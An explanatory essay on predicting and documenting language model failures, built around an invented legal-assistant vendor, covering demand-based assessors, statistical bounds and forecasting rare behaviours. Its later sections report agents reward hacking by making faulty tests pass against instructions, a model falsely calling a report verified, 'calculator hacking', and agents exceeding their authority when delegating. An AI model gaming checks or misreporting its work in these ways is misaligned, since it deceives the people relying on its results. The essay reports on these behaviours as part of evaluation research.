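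| Manner of failure | Silent: invented citations have the correct format, and stated confidence hardly changes. Separately, 9 answers at level 3 were in English, which users would notice |
| Source and date | Casewright's own test, 20 October 2026, one answer per request; two law librarians checked every citation. Void after any change to the configuration |
| Shifts not tested | Other languages; misspelled Hmong; speech converted to text; laws passed since Harrow 3's training; federal law; follow-up questions; any of these in combination |

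Because each level uses the same 200 requests, harder legal questions can't explain the rise from 6% to 31%. The legal aid office can reduce the failure rate from 31% (level 3) to 17% (level 2) if its clients write in Hmong but keep terms such as "security deposit" in English. A 17% failure rate is still far too high to skip checking the citations, especially since Harrow 3 declined no more often at level 3 than in English.

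## Can failures on new tasks be predicted from what a task demands?

Casewright's test of Hmong requests measured only one kind of shift, and no developer can run such a test for every task a customer might bring. Some researchers therefore try to predict failures on untested tasks. They rate a task's demands and a model's abilities on the same scales, and expect the model to fail when a demand exceeds the matching ability.

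ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is a method of this kind from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). *Nature* published a later version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) with a long supplement of further tests.

### How ADeLe rates a task

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each for rating a task on one kind of demand, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern areas of knowledge such as applied sciences, which include law, medicine and engineering. In a well-known psychology test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

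The levels correspond roughly to how few people can meet the demand. At level 3, a sample of 1,000 people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) extends this link by defining "human-level" as a position on scales anchored to a population.

The other two rubrics, volume and atypicality, cover things that make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it is supposed to test. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple additions marked as one question require no more arithmetic skill than one addition, but a model that gets 95% of additions right would get all ten right only 60% of the time. A separate percentage, unguessability, is the chance that a blind guess fails, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

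Atypicality measures how uncommon a task is and how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. A model may solve a famous puzzle from memory and fail a new one that needs the same reasoning. Atypicality is ADeLe's nearest equivalent to a measure of how out-of-distribution an input is. Raters can score it from the question alone, without access to the training data, but this makes the score an educated guess about what that data contains. Human raters gave an atypicality of 3 to a question about where the film director Lotte Reiniger lived in 1980 and 1981, while GPT-4o gave it a 5 and then answered it correctly.

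GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions in the collection, which came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a consensus rating for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers generally consider 0.7 good.

GPT-4o supplied the ratings and was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the results. But ratings from DeepSeek-V3 predicted failures almost as well, according to the supplement by Zhou and colleagues. GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters were also almost uncorrelated with its own wrong answers.

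### How ADeLe measures an ability

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues gave a model all the questions, then kept only those where no other demand was higher than the one they were studying. For knowledge of natural sciences, this left 3,785 questions. They plotted the model's accuracy at each level of demand and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B. A model with an ability of 4.3 can therefore still fail questions at level 4 or below. The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile.

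An ability is more stable than an average score. Llama answered 62% of those 3,785 questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its accuracy at each level and its ability would stay the same.

Differences in what tasks demand help explain why a model can do well on one "reasoning" test and badly on another. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 scored 62% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13% on the hard half. The hard half has more problems at level 4 for logic, quantitative reasoning and abstraction, which is close to the limit of what that model can do.

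*Beyond Scores* (2026) profiles 41 models in more detail, dividing mathematical ability into 35 parts. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's abilities from the whole group's results, so the estimates may change when a model is added. ADeLe avoids this by using only that model's own results. This suits documentation better, because an entry shouldn't become out of date when a competitor releases a new model.

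### Abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) against demands of (0, 4, 1, 0)

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a model that has four abilities and a task with four demands. The last row of this table shows the chance of success for each difference x, calculated as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives 50% when ability and demand are equal.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
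| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of meeting this demand | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The model will probably fail because its second ability is two levels below the task's demand, and its strength in the third can't compensate. If the second demand is for knowledge, the user could supply the relevant facts, which might lower the demand to 1 and raise the chance of meeting it to 73%.

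Combining the four chances into one prediction is harder. Their ordinary average is 67%, which wrongly predicts success. Their geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 52%. In the supplement, a formula that falls between these two averages ranked the questions best, but its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

An assessor can learn from a model's past results how the demands combine. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) defines an assessor as an external system that predicts how well another system will do on an input before that system runs, unlike a verifier, which checks the output afterwards. ADeLe's assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes the 18 demand levels and the unguessability percentage and returns the probability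 that one particular model will succeed. Training it takes about four seconds on a laptop once the ratings exist.

### How accurate are the predictions?

Zhou and colleagues tested their assessor on new questions from familiar tasks, on whole tasks left out of its training, and on whole benchmarks left out of its training. They report AUROC, which is another name for the AUC in Fomin's tests. Here it measures how often the assessor scores a question the model got right above one it got wrong. The figures are averages over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

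| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The question's text, read by a finetuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The question's text, as an average of word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

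The two rows for the question's text come from the 2025 preprint. The Nature supplement gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the full set of ratings, so the main result still holds. Two of the supplement's captions appear to swap the last two numbers.

The ratings predicted failures no better than the finetuned Llama on familiar tasks, but clearly better on new benchmarks. An assessor that reads the text can learn that questions with a certain wording are usually easy, which may be false in another benchmark. The embedding method did slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks. The probabilities predicted from the ratings were also more realistic, with a calibration error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the finetuned Llama.

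The result is less impressive when compared with the row for a single difficulty rating. GPT-4o's answer to "how difficult is this?" predicted failures on new benchmarks about as well as the finetuned Llama did, and the other ratings raised the AUROC by only 0.05, though they added more on familiar tasks and on new tasks. An AUROC of 0.75 also means that the assessor wrongly ranks one in four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, which is too often for a law firm to use it to decide which answers to leave unchecked.

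Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the Nature paper, reports about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on new tasks. This seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks in the preprint, mislabeled as accuracy. If so, it is the share of pairs of one success and one failure that were ranked correctly, not the share of correct forecasts. GPT-4o's AUROC was lower on new tasks (0.85) and new benchmarks (0.83). Even if 88% were the true accuracy, it should be compared with the 71% that always predicting success would have achieved for GPT-4o.

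All 15 models are now old, and predictions worsened most for models that reason step by step before they answer, the kind that has since become standard. For OpenAI's o1, one such model, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, which doesn't reason this way, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The model o1 answered 84% of the collection correctly and still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so the assessor had few failures to train on. This problem should be worse for today's models unless someone adds harder questions. They propose a second set of rubrics, for levels 5 to 10, that raters would apply only to questions already rated 5 or above.

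### Why difficulty for people is a poor guide

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models often handle hard questions but fail easier ones, even within one subject. People tend not to expect this, because a person who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly add two numbers. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. It also cites Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who found that people who had seen a model's earlier answers overestimated how well it would do, especially with larger models and high stakes.

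One possible reason, based on the ability profiles, is that models' abilities are more uneven than people's. People who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, so a single difficulty rating captures much of what makes a task hard for them. Among the models, very large ones had the most knowledge, while much smaller ones that had learned to reason step by step knew less but were good at logic. Two tasks that are equally hard for people may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

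For example, human raters and GPT-4o both gave the top rating for social-science knowledge to a law exam question about how a student should serve court papers on a university. GPT-4o chose the correct answer from nine options, but it failed a geometry problem that it and the human raters had rated only 3. Someone who ranked the two questions by overall difficulty would have expected the opposite.

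But human difficulty is still built into ADeLe, since its levels refer to how many people could meet each demand. ADeLe improves on plain human difficulty by dividing it into kinds and separating out length, guessing and familiarity. When Zhou and colleagues checked which ratings mattered most to the assessor's predictions, atypicality ranked only eighth for the OpenAI and Llama models and tenth for the DeepSeek ones. The most useful rating for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models was how far a question requires recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Atypicality's low rank fits the earlier evidence that unusual inputs and failures overlap only partly.

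### How many requests can a user safely accept?

A model that makes more errors can be safer to use if its errors are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other makes fewer errors overall but makes them at random. A driver using the first system can take over after dark.

The PredictaBoard benchmark therefore scores a model and an assessor as a pair. The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the score is the share of requests the pair can accept without exceeding it. Suppose a model would answer 750 of 1,000 requests correctly, and the user can tolerate errors in 10% of the accepted ones. A perfect assessor could accept 833 requests, the 750 the model gets right plus 83 it gets wrong. An assessor that guessed at random could accept none, because about 25% of any group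 it chose would be wrong.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 models with 12 simple assessors each. Most of the assessors did little better than chance, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. The best model-assessor pairs could accept a good share of questions at a 20% error tolerance, but that share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every pair below 5%. The pairs did worse on a benchmark the assessors hadn't been trained on, and different pairs did best there.

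These assessors used embeddings of the question's text, as did the weakest method in the ADeLe comparison, so demand ratings might do better. But ADeLe's AUROC doesn't give the share of requests for which a user could accept the model's answer. Integrators who want software to decide which requests go to a person should measure that share on their own requests.

### Predicting a score from a description of the test

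Sometimes a developer has an idea for a test but hasn't written any questions. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model could predict the result from a written description of the test. They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, described each test without its name or scores, and asked other models to predict the score from 0 to 100.

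GPT-5's predictions were off by about 15 points on average. Predicting the overall average every time would have been off by 21 to 23 points. Seven doctoral students who tried 20 descriptions each were off by 19.6, which suggests that the task is hard for people too, although the sample was small. GPT-5 was just as accurate on 79 results that had just appeared, so its accuracy probably didn't come only from memorized scores.

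An error of 15 points is far too large when predicting a failure rate. If the true rate is 6%, a prediction of 21% would be a typical error. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two versions of a test would be harder, especially when the difference was large. A developer could use these comparisons to decide which test to build first.

Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy. In about a third of them, the predictor underestimated how much mistakes accumulate over several steps, as in the ten additions. In another 22, the prediction relied on a model's general ability carrying over to a task where it didn't. A person planning tests could easily make the same mistakes.

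### What a profile adds to a model's documentation

Unlike a list of failure modes, an ability profile can help predict how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tested. It would be most useful in the fields for the boundary and for what nobody has tested. For example, Casewright might add this invented note: "Harrow 3's ability in applied-science knowledge, which includes law, is 4.1. We rated 1,000 customer requests from August 2026, and 12% demanded level 5. We have not tested those, but expect the model to get fewer than half of them right." An integrator could rate its own requests in the same way and compare several models before buying one.

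Demand ratings can also show what a test covered. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on several other abilities, and that three tests of reasoning about time had few hard questions. A model card that reports scores on such tests would be more informative if it included each test's range of demands.

However, the profile can't replace the list. Like an out-of-distribution detector, it can't show how the model will fail, so it doesn't distinguish an invented court case, which could get a lawyer fined, from a harmless admission that the model doesn't know. It also can't show whether the user would notice the error.

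It also misses failures that depend on wording. Two versions of a question usually get the same demand ratings, even if one includes the user's mistaken opinion and leads the model to agree with it. No rubric specifically covers the language of a request, so switching from English to Hmong would affect the ratings only indirectly, for instance by making the request more atypical.

A larger gap is that comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands leaves out propensities, meaning what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, Claude probably could have run the revenue report that it falsely called verified, so this comparison would have predicted success. Greater ability may even make deception worse, because a more capable model can deceive more convincingly.

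Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this gap and encourage others to write rubrics for propensities. One co-author, who admits to being probably biased, describes the method in *recent progress on the science of evaluations* and finds that extension particularly exciting. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures propensities and uses ADeLe's demand ratings to help predict risky responses before a model gives them.

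The collection also contains few tasks in which a model has to act, see the result and adapt. The later demands of such a task depend on the model's earlier actions, so nobody can rate them all in advance. For example, if a model deletes the wrong file, it may then have to recover that file, and ratings of the original request would not have included that demand.

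## What can testing say about failures that have not been observed?

An ability profile can help predict errors on an untested task, but it gives no upper bound on how often a particular failure occurs. Suppose Casewright worries that its assistant might show one customer text from another customer's conversation. Its staff check 3,000 answers and find no leak. The assistant may never leak text, or it may do so too rarely for a leak to appear in 3,000 answers.

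### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.1%. If customers use the assistant ten million times a day, the test can't rule out 10,000 leaks a day, though the true number may be zero. To bring the bound down to one leak a day, Casewright would need 30 million clean trials.

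Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes more trials than putting an upper limit on it. Running 300,000 trials without a failure would be enough to set that limit at 1 in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about ten million trials.

The rule also assumes that the staff notice every failure. If they notice only half of the leaks, 3,000 trials count as only 1,500, and the bound doubles to 0.2%.

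One harmless answer to a request doesn't show that a language model will always answer it safely, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

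### Do the trials resemble real use?

The bound applies only to the mix of requests from which the testers drew their trials. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) uses the engineering term "operational profile" for how often each kind of request and condition occurs in use. Zhao separates testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates reliability, and cites a study of nine IBM software products to show why the distinction matters. About a third of the faults in those products would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

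A test set whose questions somebody chose usually violates the assumption. If Casewright's staff wrote 3,000 requests designed to provoke a leak and none did, the result would be encouraging. But it would not put an upper limit on the leak rate in actual use, because a leak might depend on something ordinary that nobody thought to include, such as two customers uploading files with the same name.

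In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared a representative test with a curated one. For the representative test, they took the openings of randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the replies to forecast how common 20 kinds of misbehaviour would be after release. The curated test used prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, and it covered only some of the 20 kinds. Among those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the representative test predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time and the curated test 54%.

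For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were not reliably better overall than the simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was 21 times too low, apparently because the simulated environment didn't match the real one.

Out-of-distribution inputs can make a bound badly misleading. Suppose that 2% of real requests are in Hmong, but all 3,000 trials were in English. The 0.1% bound then applies only to the other 98% of requests. If the assistant leaked on every Hmong request, the overall rate could be about 2.1%, or 210,000 leaks a day, even though the English trials found no leaks.

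A random sample of 3,000 real requests would have included about 60 in Hmong. If those also passed, the 0.1% bound would apply to current use as a whole, but the bound for Hmong alone would be about 5%. Neither bound would apply to a language that customers start using next month.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has listed

The rule of three requires a definition of the failure. Casewright's staff were looking for leaks, so their clean result is not evidence about other kinds of failure.

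For kinds of failure not yet listed, developers can use a method that Alan Turing devised while working on the German Enigma code and I. J. Good published in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Good later recalled that Turing had given him a simple justification for the method but had forgotten the details himself.

Suppose Casewright logs 200 failures and sorts them into modes, and 18 of the failures belong to modes that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate is that 18/200, or 9%, of further failures from the same source will belong to modes not yet on the list. This is because any of the 200 failures could equally well have arrived last, and in 18 of those 200 cases the last failure would have been the first in its mode.

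The algebra is short. Let pᵢ be the share of all failures that belong to mode i. The chance that the next failure belongs to a mode absent from the first n is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of modes seen exactly once is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is nearly the same as the first sum.

The 9% is a share of failures, not of all answers. If the assistant fails in 6% of its answers, about 0.5% of all answers would contain an unlisted kind of failure. The estimate doesn't show what those failures are or how much harm they do.

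It is also imprecise for a log of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N)

For N = 200 and γ = 0.05, this comes to 36 percentage points. The guarantee holds for every possible mix of modes, so the actual error will usually be much smaller. But Casewright would need to log more than 10,000 failures to guarantee an error below five points.

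The estimate can be far too low if the logged failures aren't independent. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) constructs an example with far more kinds than observations, in which each kind appears several times in a row. If customers reported every new kind of failure two or three times in a row, at most two kinds in the log would appear only once. The estimate from 200 reports would then be 1% or less, although the true chance that the next report describes a new kind would be about 40%. Casewright should therefore count each incident once and exclude failures from an automated search, which is designed to return to the same weaknesses.

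The result also depends on how finely the staff divide failures into modes. If they put every false statement about a case into one mode, fewer modes will appear only once, and the list will look more complete.

Software testers have an easier version of this problem. They use programs called fuzzers to generate huge numbers of inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats each new behaviour, such as a new path through the code, as a newly discovered species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no input has exposed an error, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will. Software can record automatically whether a path is new, but somebody has to judge whether a language model's answer shows a new kind of behaviour.

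Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's use after release. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would catch any kind that appeared ten times or more in the samples. Under those assumptions, the audit had at least a 95% chance of catching every new kind that occurred at a rate of 0.00286% or more. The audit found no new kinds, but one with a rate just below that threshold could still occur about 286 times in ten million uses.

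The assumption about the audit is hard to check. The reported evidence for it is that the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, before GPT-5.1's release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Forecasting from a small test

When developers know which failure they are worried about, they may be able to forecast how likely it is across many more uses than were tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate the probability p that the model's answer to each test request will show the behaviour. Even if every answer in the test is acceptable, p will be higher for some requests than for others.

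They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look at the highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that the top scores often follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that about one request in n exceeds, and a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger values of n.

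In the following invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the last two from the forecast. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces −ln p by a third.

| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest request | Chance that its answer is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | About 1 in 60 |

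A developer who saw only the first two rows might reasonably ignore the problem. According to the forecast, 100,000 requests will probably include one to which the model gives a bad answer fairly often.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested up to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, then forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests would elicit it. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test scores.

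The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. A developer should therefore use such a forecast to decide whether to investigate, and shouldn't publish it as a failure rate.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key term. They correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

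The method fits a line to ten scores, so the result depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the test. The researchers tried it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while a popular assistant's deployment may be millions of times larger. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same distribution. If one real request in 50,000 is of a kind absent from the test, the line contains no information about that kind. The method also doesn't account for users who change their requests after seeing what works.

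Later work has improved the measurements more than it has solved these problems. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will give any harmful answer, not just one particular sentence. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the unaltered model. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an integrator such as Casewright usually lacks.

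They also found that an innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Their forecasts for unseen requests were accurate, but the forecasting task was easy. They randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test and the simulated deployment, so the test included another version of almost every "unseen" request.

Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the inputs. On one template for school mathematics problems, about 82% of the failures of a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their software learns which values tend to cause failures and tests them more often. If an input is 50 times more common in the test than in the original mix, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. At best, this reduced the number of trials by a factor of 156. But the software can't identify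 these values until it has found some failures, and the researchers left out combinations of model and template that produced too few.

The weighting also works only if the test includes every kind of input on which the model might fail. Zhao writes that weighting "cannot replace observations from excluded regions". For example, reweighting the results of an English test cannot provide evidence about how the model handles Hmong.

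In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from a mathematically defined distribution and estimate how often these prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method needs as few as 200 trials and no access to the model's internals. They warn that the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

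### Can any list cover open-ended inputs?

People often argue that no finite list can cover all of a language model's failures, because users can ask it anything. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

We can learn a lot about a pocket calculator from a few well-chosen tests, even though it accepts more sums than anyone could test, because it uses the same procedure for all of them. Language models are much less regular. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A correct answer to one request is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer similar requests correctly.

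People also keep finding new uses for these models. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that evaluating the risks of a general model with no defined operating envelope is intractable because it has so many applications.

Engineers already document systems that face open-ended conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can list every driving situation. Carmakers instead define an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated car is supposed to work, such as particular roads, weather and times of day. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) describes this as replacing an infinite range of conditions with a defined set of parameters that engineers can test. Khlaaf proposes defining operational design domains for AI too, including general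 models.

Engineers can also restrict how a model is used. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) says that the surrounding system should ensure that a trained component receives only the inputs it was designed for. Engineers can also describe a class of failures without listing its members. For example, "cites a nonexistent decision" covers an unlimited number of invented cases, and an automatic lookup catches most of them whatever the user typed.

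This reply is strongest when a restriction doesn't depend on understanding the request. If Casewright's assistant has no means of sending email, no request can make it send one. The reply also works fairly well for conditions that software can detect reliably, such as the language of a long message.

Restrictions on subject matter are harder to enforce. A car can detect rain with a sensor, but a person or another model has to decide whether a question concerns state law, and either can be wrong. Even if the restriction works perfectly, people can still ask an unlimited number of questions about state law in English.

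The reply therefore helps Casewright much more than the developer of Harrow 3. A legal product can refuse medical questions and lose little, while people buy access to a general model because it accepts almost any task. A boundary makes either company's list of failures more useful, but not complete. Both companies still need representative trials and the rule of three for evidence that failures inside the boundary are rare enough.

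### Wording for a card

A phrase such as "no known leaks" could mean that Casewright checked a million answers or none. The following invented entries separate the possibilities.

| Status | Wording on the card |
|---|---|
| Tested and not seen | "We checked 3,000 answers to a random sample of customers' English requests from October 2026. None revealed another customer's conversation. For requests like these, the rate could still be as high as 0.1% (95% upper bound)." |
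| Tested too little to be reassuring | "Only 60 of those requests included an uploaded file. None caused a leak, but the rate for such requests could be as high as 5%." |
| Not tested | "We have not tested for leaks in Hmong or any other language except English. The results above set no limit on the rate in those languages." |
| Blocked | "The assistant cannot send email or change customers' files. This would no longer be true if we gave it those tools." |
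| Unlisted kinds | "We found 200 failures of all kinds in a separate random sample of English requests. Eighteen were the only example of their kind, so we expect about 9% of further failures in such requests to be of kinds not listed here." |

The first entry gives a bound that a customer can compare with a requirement. A law firm that can accept leaks in at most 0.05% of answers should not treat the clean test as sufficient, even though the true rate may well be lower. Casewright would need about 6,000 clean trials to show that the rate is within that limit.

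## How far does a tested description hold once the model is in use?

Casewright's 0.1% bound on leaks applies to one version of its assistant, answering a random sample of requests from October 2026. By December, customers may phrase their requests differently, the company may have edited the system prompt, and some law firms may have several assistants working together. Even an accurate record of the October test may then be a poor guide to how the assistant behaves.

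### One added sentence

A failure rate can depend on a sentence that seems harmless. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Some agents made the faulty test pass anyway, an example of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

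Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they were also told that a submission would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. That sentence didn't permit cheating, and the instructions still prohibited it. Among agents who weren't given the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Those agents had also been told that they were part of a team, so the groups differed in two ways, but the sentence is the likelier explanation for so large a difference.

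Instructions can also reduce cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models' tendency to cheat, for example by searching the internet for published solutions, fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. A developer who tested only with the strict instructions would record the lower rate, but an integrator with a different system prompt might see a rate close to the higher one.

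The stricter instructions also changed how the models cheated, from searching the web to probing the software that ran the test. In four models, a stricter prompt increased cheating. That finding is less certain than the average because the study's 1,518 runs work out to one for each combination of model, task and prompt. If a model cheats in 2 of 23 runs with one prompt and 4 of 23 with another, chance could easily explain the difference.

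Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one trial and fail on the next. Pan and colleagues recommend recording how often all the repeated trials of a task succeed. Suppose two products both fail in 6% of trials. The first always fails on the same 6% of requests, and the second has a 6% chance of failing on any request. If testers run every request eight times, the first product succeeds all eight times on 94% of the requests, and the second on 61% (0.94⁸). A lawyer could catch many of the second product's errors by asking twice and comparing the answers, but asking again wouldn't reveal the first product's errors.

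### New tools and further training

A product can start to fail in a new way even if the model stays the same. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure from its archive. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. A test with an up-to-date archive would not have revealed the problem. They also cite experiments with deliberately introduced network faults, where an agent's reliability depended on the software around it as well as on the model.

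Further training can affect behaviour unrelated to the training examples. Vaid cites a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, who found that finetuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. If Casewright finetuned Harrow 3 to draft contracts, it could not assume that its tests for leaks still applied, even though the new examples did not involve privacy.

### Long runs

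An agent that works for hours has more chances to fail than a chatbot that answers one question. Its steps also usually aren't independent, because it keeps reading the conversation so far.

Vaid measured the effect of this history by giving agents two problems in a row. Seventy percent of the agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully during the first problem cheated on the second, when no teammate's work was visible, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions. The gap nearly closed (39% against 32%) when a new agent did the second problem and could read the first agent's notes but not its conversation. A developer could therefore reduce this carry-over by starting a new session for each task. An entry should also state how long the tested sessions were.

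Delegation also lengthens the chain. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed work down a hierarchy. In some of these hierarchies, agents completed more tasks as the chain grew longer but also exceeded their authority more often. A test that recorded only task completion would have shown an improvement despite the added violations.

### From one agent to a group

Vaid's main finding is that a cheating rate measured on a lone agent didn't hold for groups. In teams of 4 and 16, agents shared a record of the code each teammate submitted in the previous round. Software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. In total, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

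These teams produced their own cheats, so the agents that saw one might have differed in other ways from those that didn't. In a controlled experiment, Vaid planted the cheats:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

A teammate's example can't explain the whole gap between 7% and 94%. In the first row, where there was no cheat to copy, 44% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 7% in the original test of lone agents. The instructions about acceptance probably account for much of the increase from 7% to 44%.

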